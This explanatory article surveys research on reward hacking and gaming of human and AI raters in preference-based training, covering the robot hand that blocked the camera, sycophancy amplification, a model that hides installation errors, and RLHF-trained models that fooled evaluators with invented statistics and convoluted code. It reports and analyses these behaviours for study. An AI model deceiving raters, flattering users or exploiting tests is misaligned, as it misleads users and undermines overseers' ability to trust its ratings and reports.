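# Gaming of human and AI raters in preference-based training, and how far the evidence reaches beyond chatbots

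## How does training on ratings work, and what counts as gaming the rater?

Preference-based training teaches an AI system from ratings of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people trained a robot to grasp objects by choosing the better of two video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

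The method has since moved from robots to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of ChatGPT's success, and it remains one stage in the training of most chatbots. A chatbot might earn approval for a wrong answer, much as the robot earned approval for a grasp that never happened.

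### From an output to a changed model

Engineers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do or write next. The *rater* is whoever or whatever scores the policy's outputs. It may be an annotator paid by a developer to rate outputs for training, a user reacting to an output they asked for, or another AI model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the basic loop for Atari games and simulated robots. A program cuts the behaviour of the policy, the neural network being trained, into clips of one or two seconds. An annotator sees two clips and picks the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy by trial and error, but this takes hundreds or thousands of hours of scored behaviour, far more than anyone could watch. So the researchers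 trained a second neural network, a *reward model*, on the annotators' choices and used it to score the policy's behaviour. The annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of that behaviour.

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs into a score for each item. It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which, like chess ratings, uses the gap between two scores to calculate the chance that one item beats the other.

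P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two items. A has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, and an 88% chance if its score is two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many recent experiments do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 16 answers per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the spread of the group's scores, and reinforces the answers that come out above zero. A rater who gives every answer ten points too many therefore does not affect training,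 because subtracting the average removes the extra points. Rating errors affect what the policy learns only when they change some answers' scores more than others'.

Most pipelines also limit how far the policy can drift from the starting model. A *KL penalty* lowers the score more as the policy puts more probability on outputs that the starting model would rarely have produced. According to Lambert, this is the most popular such limit in RLHF as of 2026. The policy is then trained to raise the training reward, which is the score minus the penalty.

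Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the standard form of this loop for language models. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Most of the rankings covered answers from before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model had to score answers that were increasingly unlike those it had learned from.

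### People, AI judges and rubrics as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI comparison at less than a cent. Large-scale use of AI raters began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The team at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles. For each pair of answers to a harmful request, a language model received one principle at random and chose the answer that fitted it better. The team combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on both. The rest of the training was the same as with human feedback.

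A shorter pipeline drops the reward model. Instead, an *AI judge*, a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to score outputs, rates each answer during training, and the policy is trained directly on that score. The judge often uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. In Yang and colleagues' version, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the practice back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which used general principles. The main change since then is that developers now usually write a separate rubric for every prompt.

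### Three quantities and two places for a gap

Suppose a user asks how much tax she owes on the sale of a flat. The policy replies with the wrong figure, in a tidy table that shows every step. An annotator who knows little about tax and has only two minutes gives the reply eight out of ten. The reward model predicts nine, because it has learned from many comparisons that annotators tend to prefer answers with tables.

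*True quality* is what the developer wants the ratings to measure. Here that is mostly whether the figure is right, and the answer's true quality is low. The rater's score is eight. The *training reward* is the reward model's score of nine, minus any KL penalty. The nine is too high because the annotator overrated the answer and the reward model overrated it a little further.

In the robot hand case, the gap arose at the rater. The evaluator saw the scene from one angle and misjudged it, so even a perfect copy of the evaluator's preferences would have rewarded the trick. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

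Christiano and colleagues also ran into the other gap while training a policy to play the video game Pong. A program stood in for the annotator and always chose the clip with the higher game score, so the rater made no mistakes. The researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the rater's preference for higher scores. The remedy was to collect new comparisons throughout training.

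Games suit this kind of test because they have a true score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses that score both to simulate annotators and to check the trained policy. Outside games, researchers can show that a reward model has gone wrong by sending the policy's latest outputs back to the original rater and seeing whether the rater agrees with the reward model's scores. Showing that the rater has gone wrong requires something the rater did not have, such as an answer key, a second camera or an expert with more time. More ratings of the same kind will fix a poor reward model, but if the rater is at fault, they only train the reward model to reproduce the rater's mistake more accurately.

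Published examples don't always show whether a model exploited a flaw in the rater or in the reward model trained on the rater's comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that models they had trained for too long added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to hostile prompts. The AI judge may have overrated reassurance. Or reassurance may have merely coincided with good answers in the comparisons, and the reward model learned to reward the reassurance itself. The sample answers are consistent with both explanations. The source of the flaw is easier to identify when an AI judge scores answers directly, because there is no reward model that could have introduced it.

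### What counts as gaming the rater

A policy *games a rater* when it earns higher ratings in ways that do not improve true quality. *Reward hacking* is the broader category of raising any training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The Pong rallies were reward hacking, but they did not game the rater, because the rater would have marked them down.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea precise for AI judges. They write a judge's score as a sum:

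score = true quality + bias + noise

They define hacking as the stretch of training in which the average bias term grows while average true quality stays flat or falls. This test is strict, because a policy can also game a judge while its work is improving, if some of the rise in its score comes from the bias term. However, hacking in the strict sense is much easier to recognise in data.

Random rater errors don't count as gaming, because they favour no particular kind of output and so give the policy nothing to move towards. People misclick and lose attention, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. With few ratings, a reward model can fit these errors as if they were preferences, but that is a fault in the reward model, not gaming of the rater. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while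 AI ratings have low noise and high bias. If so, AI judges should be easier to game, because their mistakes repeat. This is only a rule of thumb, though, and human mistakes can be repeatable too. The person watching the robot hand could be fooled the same way every time.

Honest disagreement about quality is a harder case. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, so someone outside the group may dislike the result without anyone having been fooled. A workable test for gaming is to show the rater what they missed and ask again. The robot's evaluator would surely have changed the verdict after seeing the scene from the side, whereas a contractor who likes long answers may still like them.

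Raters sometimes reward the wrong behavior because they correctly follow flawed instructions. Anthropic's earlier assistants tended to dodge sensitive questions, and Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the developers asked workers only to pick the more harmless reply. Dodging a question is harmless, so the workers chose correctly, but the developers wanted more than harmlessness.

Hacking an automatic test is a related problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, cites reports from the evaluation organisation METR of models that exploited visible test cases, reused cached answers or manipulated the timer. Those models raised a score without misleading anyone's judgement, so this is reward hacking and not gaming a rater. The boundary is not settled, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups camera-angle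 tricks with rewriting tests because both interfere with the channel through which oversight works. The robot hand still counts as gaming a rater, because a person's mistaken judgement produced the reward.

Raters can also cheat, for example by clicking at random to finish sooner or by handing the work to a chatbot. This corrupts the ratings, but it would happen even if the policy never changed.

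A policy can game its rater without intending to, although OpenAI's phrase "trick the evaluators" suggests a plan. At some point the hand drifted in front of the camera, the clip won its comparison, and the update made that movement more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that more capable models can come to represent the evaluator as something separate from the task and deliberately try to influence it. That claim needs its own evidence, beyond a rise in ratings without a rise in quality.

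### A general hazard, or an artefact of faulty setups?

Researchers agree that gaming happens but disagree about what it depends on. Wang, Tian and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They argue that any evaluator compresses a rich notion of quality into a simple score, so some good and bad outputs will get the same score, and strong optimisation will find the bad ones where they are easier to produce. The argument is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and a survey of known failures cannot show how often training goes well.

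On the other view, each case comes from a particular defect that a competent team could fix. The two failures of 2017 fit this view fairly well, since one needed lines on a screen and the other needed a better schedule for collecting comparisons.

If the general view is right, gaming should occur even with raters that nobody has sabotaged, and with people as well as AI judges. It should persist despite reasonable precautions such as a KL penalty or a better judge, and when developers close one loophole, the policy should eventually find another. If the artefact view is right, gaming should occur mostly in setups where researchers planted a flaw or withheld information from the rater, and it should not return after the flaw is fixed, even under long training.

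A negative result is weaker evidence when training was short. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in an AI judge by adding a bonus to its score for features such as self-praise or particular words. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was so rare in the other two that the policy had not yet discovered it, so those runs may not support the artefact view. The six positive runs show that a policy can find a planted flaw, but they don't show that ordinary judges have flaws worth exploiting.

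Yang and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions against a cheap AI judge, without planting anything for it to exploit. That judge and a stronger one from another company both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 of 600, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. If the training judge were merely more generous, the gap between the scores would have stayed constant, so the divergence is a better sign of gaming than the size of the gap. The researchers concede that this is not proof, because the stronger judge is also a model and its errors might change as the policy does.

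## Why does optimisation find a rater's mistakes?

A point that a rater awards by mistake counts as much in training as a point that the output deserved. Training can therefore make wrongly rewarded behaviour more common along with good behaviour, but some mistakes spread much further than others. A short formula for the policy that training aims at gives a first answer to which mistakes spread furthest.

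### The policy that training aims at

Let y stand for one possible output, such as an answer to a prompt, and r(y) for its score. The starting model produces y with probability π0(y), and the trained policy produces it with probability π(y). Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π0)

KL(π, π0) measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the trained policy's own outputs, and it is zero if training changed nothing. The developer chooses β, which is the price of moving. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible policy has a simple form:

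π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiply each output's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then scale the results so that they add up to one.

If a policy is optimal, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve it. Extra probability on y adds r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) per unit to the objective, apart from a constant, so this value must be the same for every y. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

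Korbak and colleagues interpret training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model as a way of updating beliefs. The starting model is the prior belief and the scores are evidence, so a rater's mistake is false evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. If the rater mistakenly gives a bad output the highest score, that policy produces only that output.

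A small β makes moving cheap and so allows strong optimisation, while a large β keeps optimisation weak. In the weak case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula reduces to

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (r − r̄)/β)

Here r is the average reward for one kind of output, and r̄ is the average reward over everything the starting model produces. A kind of output becomes more common if its reward is above average, even if it is not the best. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more general rule, that an outcome becomes more common when its reward exceeds the average reward of the outcomes it competes with. They used it to explain why a robot learned to open the wrong drawer. A chatbot's answer competes with the other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO makes that comparison directly by subtracting the group's average reward.

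### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a set of questions are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 70% are plainly wrong. The rater scores these 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The table shows the result of applying the formula to these invented numbers. Its last two rows cover harder questions, of which the model at first answers only 1% correctly.

| | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Plainly wrong |
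|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, before training | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Ordinary questions, β = 0.5 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary questions, β = 0.1 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Hard questions, before training | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Hard questions, β = 0.1 | 21% | 78% | 0% |

On the ordinary questions, the average reward starts at 0.36. Correct answers and convincing errors both score well above that, so both become more common and plain errors become rarer. At β = 0.5, the share of each has more than doubled. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see the improvement but miss the increase in convincing errors.

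Stronger optimisation eventually helps here, because the rater prefers correct answers. Once the plain errors have mostly gone, the alternatives to convincing errors are mainly correct answers, so convincing errors score below the average. Their share peaks at about 23%, near β = 0.27, and then declines, though at β = 0.1 it is still above its starting level.

The rater is no worse at judging the hard questions, but optimisation produces worse results on them. They start with ten convincing errors for every correct answer, and at β = 0.1 a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 2.7. Correct answers outnumber convincing errors only when β falls below about 0.04.

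The result is different if the rater slightly prefers the convincing error, scoring it 1.1 instead of 0.9 on the ordinary questions. As β falls, accuracy climbs to about 54% near β = 0.24, then drops back to 42% at β = 0.1 and about 1% at β = 0.02, while the average reward rises throughout. This is overoptimisation, in which the training reward still rises while true quality falls. Luo and colleagues treat it as a later stage of the same process. In their account, convincing failures first become more common alongside successes, then displace them if the failures have the highest scores.

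### Agreement with the user as a convincing error

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the same formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(r/β) across the starting model's answers. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The effect also depends on the starting model, because if it nearly always corrects the user, there is little agreement to amplify.

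To trace the gap in scores back to the annotators, the researchers assume a reward model that reproduces the annotators' choices perfectly. The gap then depends on the average log-odds that annotators pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one, which can favour a different answer than a majority vote would. For example, annotators might pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They favour agreement in most pairs, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

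The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess at the answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then used *best-of-N*, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

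That supports the rule well, and it also shows that these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. It is weaker evidence about training, because best-of-N only selects among answers and leaves the model unchanged. The team did find that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, which fits the theory but does not show what caused the increase.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person is more likely to believe a mistake in the prompt. If so, ratings from users would be riskier than ratings from annotators who grade other people's prompts.

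### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some raters judge sensibly but cannot see everything, like the evaluator who watched the robot hand from one angle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater as someone who sees part of the evidence, forms a belief about what might have produced it, and scores the average value of those possibilities. Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks instead of how good it is. The gap between the two has a simple breakdown:

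apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which the rater scores behaviour too high, and underestimation is the average amount by which the rater scores it too low. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways a policy can fail compared with the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases overestimation and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces underestimation but is actually worse, because it sacrifices too much performance to make a good impression.

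Their main theorem concerns cases where the best-looking policy has higher apparent value but lower true value than the truly best policy. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one then widens the gap between apparent and true value, which can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The best-looking policy must therefore show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a rater who chooses noisily but rationally given their beliefs, and evidence that is always the same for the same events. It doesn't assume that the policy intends to deceive anyone.

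In the paper's running example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time, a success is worth 4 and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. An honest attempt is then worth 1 on average. A hidden failure is worth −3 because the user has to find the problem later, so hiding errors lowers the average to 0.5.

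Now suppose the log is empty. The rater puts a 10% chance on a hidden failure and a 90% chance on the assistant never having tried, which is worth 0. The rater therefore scores the log at −0.3, when the hidden failure is really worth −3. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 1.85, so training favours it over the honest attempt. This behaviour is called deceptive inflation, and training reinforces it unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

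A rater's suspicion can also lead the assistant to behave worse, though. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message, and a sceptical rater assumes that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant learns to print a long log, which is called overjustification. The log leaves the rater better informed but worse off overall, because they would rather not read it.

A developer who knew what the rater believes after seeing each log could correct for those beliefs during training. In small tests, this correction found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training did not, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction cannot always work, because two outcomes that look identical to the rater get the same rating however many ratings the developer collects.

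### Can a flawed reward be safe to optimise?

A developer might accept a training reward that leaves things out, provided it never favours worse behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks when such a reward exists. It calls a reward *hackable* if it prefers one policy to another when the true reward prefers the other. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

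The reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 rooms but earns a reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic is worth one room but earns 1, so the worse policy earns the higher reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can choose any random policy, an unhackable reward must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not help. If the robot must instead choose from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable reward always exists. Language models usually choose their words at random, so the result for random policies is the relevant one for them.

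A reward is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if no training run would ever move from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter test, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from.

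Under that test, whether hacking occurred on the hard questions above depends on how much harm a convincing error does. If every error is worth 0, training raised the average value of an answer from 0.01 to 0.21, and there was no hacking. If a convincing error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, training lowered the average from −0.09 to −0.57.

A reward model's low prediction error does not guarantee low *regret* after optimisation, as Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 (cited by Luo and colleagues). Regret is the difference in true quality between the trained policy and the best one available.

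If one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers to the ordinary questions is a worthless string of text that the reward model mistakenly scores 2.0, the average error over those answers is only 0.0002. Under the formula, such strings make up 0.2% of answers after optimisation at β = 0.5, but 90% at β = 0.1. A developer who checked a thousand of the starting model's answers would have about a one in ten chance of seeing even one.

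Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two outputs correctly. The rater in the table ranked every pair correctly, yet convincing errors still increased. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which the formula depends on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives different outputs almost the same score.

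### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement on which much of the later work builds. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for the annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train other, mostly much smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against those models and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the training reward kept climbing. After reinforcement learning it followed a simple curve:

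gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller b. The larger policy did not overoptimise more than the smaller one, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

At any given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score, so it worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the value of a penalty depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. If these are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can bring ever higher true quality. If they are more common, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while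 being no better than the starting model, even with a penalty. Such errors appeared to be extremely rare in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured.

The problem persists in methods that drop the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, using the language model GPT-4 to judge true quality.

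More comparisons do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. Collecting more data raises that ceiling, but doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

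In these gold-model experiments the rater cannot be wrong, because the gold model's score defines true quality. The experiments measure how badly a reward model copies its rater. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and give the robot hand as an example of what their setup leaves out. Shapira's and Lang's theorems cover that other case, in which the reward model perfectly copies a rater who makes mistakes, but there is no comparable curve for human raters.

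### From an incentive to a behaviour

A higher reward for a convincing error pushes training towards it, but a particular policy may not reach it. The formula multiplies each output's starting probability, so an exploit that the starting model never produces stays at zero. A real training run also learns only from the outputs it samples. With GRPO and 16 answers per prompt, about 85% of groups on the hard questions contain no correct answer, so a convincing error often has the top score. The worthless string, however, would appear in only about one group in 600, and training might end long before it took over. The risk therefore depends on exposure as well as the size of the rater's mistake, where exposure is a flaw's starting frequency multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

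Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation when training adjusts the whole network, because such training can create behaviour that the starting model did not show. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

The theory also has to take the rater's scores as given. The table assumed a rater who gives convincing errors a score of 0.9. If the score were 0.2, convincing errors would become less common from the start on the ordinary questions, but would still become more common at first on the hard ones. Experiments with people are needed to find out how generously they score convincing errors.

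## Have models learned to fool the people who rate them?

The 2017 example of a robot hand fooling its evaluator is only an anecdote. OpenAI described it in a blog post with one short clip but did not say how many comparisons the trick won. Christiano and colleagues do not mention it in their research paper on the same method.

The paper's own experiments are more encouraging. Contractors compared clips of eight simulated robots, and the team then checked the trained policies against each task's true reward, which the training had never used. Depending on the task, a human comparison was anywhere from half as useful to just as useful as one from a program that made no mistakes. For one robot, human comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot standing upright.

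However, a viewer could see nearly everything that mattered in these tasks. The standard versions penalise large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because torque isn't visible in a video. If they had kept it, a policy could have earned good ratings for violent movements that the true reward penalised.

### A summariser that learned to copy

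Errors are harder to spot in text than in video, because a reader has to check the text against something else. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Workers hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. The researchers used 60,000 of these choices for each kind of text, and kept collecting them during training so that the reward model would stay accurate as GPT-2's summaries changed.

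The policy learned to copy sentences from the source text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post about the same experiment, reports that 92% of the sentences in the starting model's news summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 2.5% after training. For Reddit posts, the share fell from 96% to 29%. The policy copied selectively. It took the opening of a news article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time if the article began with an uninformative preamble.

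The models learned to copy partly because workers correctly followed incomplete instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate. The starting model already copied occasionally, workers chose those summaries more often than ones with invented details, and training made copying more common. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and judged 6 of the starting model's and 29 of the trained model's to be accurate.

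But the workers also preferred the copied summaries to summaries written by people, even though the researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They liked the first three sentences of the article even more than the trained model's summaries. OpenAI's explanation, inferred from these choices, is that the workers wanted to finish quickly, and choosing whichever summary copied from the article was a fast way to avoid inaccuracy.

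Some of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices and with the workers on 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Ziegler and colleagues therefore call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices trained it, because a high score shows only that the model has fitted those people's choices. The workers will probably take the same shortcuts in the final test that they took in training.

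OpenAI's researchers returned to summarisation a year later and supervised the ratings more closely. Workers then agreed with researchers almost as often as researchers agreed with one another, and the team checked that the new models were not simply copying the source text. This fits the view that gaming comes from particular faulty setups. But the researchers could notice that workers were rewarding something else because they could recognise a good summary themselves. Noticing this is much harder in tasks where even a careful expert needs hours to find a mistake.

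### Testing raters against an answer key

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this problem in tasks that are slow to check but have a reliable answer key. One task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words). The team kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The answer key came from readers who had no time limit.

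The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

The researchers trained one policy on the programming problems and two, with different reward models, on the reading questions. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier study. The *general* reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

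Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between human verdicts and true correctness was lower, at 0.49.

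In the human study, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers screened out careless evaluators beforehand and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The study took 150 hours of human work and used 250 questions for each comparison.

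| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three runs, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. This rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

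The other columns show what kinds of mistakes evaluators made. On programs, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra errors were wrong programs that evaluators accepted. In the task-specific reading run, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6. If correctness was flat, evaluators must have both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, with the wrongful rejections rising by about 5 points as a share of all answers.

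The readers had three minutes to read 3,700 words, which requires about five times the normal reading speed. Even before training, their error rate was over 40%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The programming evaluators started out more accurate, so the rise in their errors is better evidence about raters who have a real chance of finding the mistake.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading runs and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), though, because there were only ten programmers. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since the readers used the full three minutes for both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

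### How the trained models won approval

Both reading models invented evidence, but the starting model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's looked authoritative. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics. The evaluators explained their judgments in writing, and the one who judged this answer cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The starting model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout, so evaluators lost this easy sign that something was wrong.

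The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the starting model's. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied instead on three to five tests of their own. The programs often passed all of these tests. They also had fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Some of these programs may have fooled people because they were closer to being right. In two of the examples that Wen and colleagues print, the trained model's program passed more of the full set of APPS tests than the starting model's (about 27% against none, and about 45% against 34%). In two others it passed fewer (about 27% against 58%, and about 33% against 58%). A program that handles the simple cases but fails the hard ones is still wrong, but it is better than one that fails everything, and naturally harder to reject. A clean test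 of gaming would compare programs that pass the same share of the full tests.

In a second experiment, the team trained other policies directly on the answer key, so only correct answers and fully correct programs earned a reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than in the main runs. On programs, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong programs so convincing.

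The same comparison is less informative for the reading questions. Training with the answer key rewarded only the choice of answer, so it did not select for persuasive arguments. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often reported being unsure. The comparison therefore changed both the accuracy of the reward and whether arguments affected it at all. A fairer comparison would reward good arguments, but only when they supported the correct answer.

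Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier method works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the new programs. Success on planted misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch errors that arose in training.

### A rerun with the full story

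Wen and colleagues presented their pipeline as standard practice that did nothing to push the models towards misleading anyone. A second group of researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, reran part of it with the published code and disputed this. They reproduced the basic pattern in the reading run with the general reward model: the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. They also found that their trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

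The cause was in the code, which gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, less than a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o, a stronger model, whether these fragments contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86–88% did not. The policy therefore had to guess most answers, and always giving the same letter was as good a way to guess as any other.

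The reward model received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check any claim against the source, and could detect little beyond whether an argument sounded right. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, but the main text does not discuss this limitation. Because the policy could not find the answer and the reward model could not verify it, training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness.

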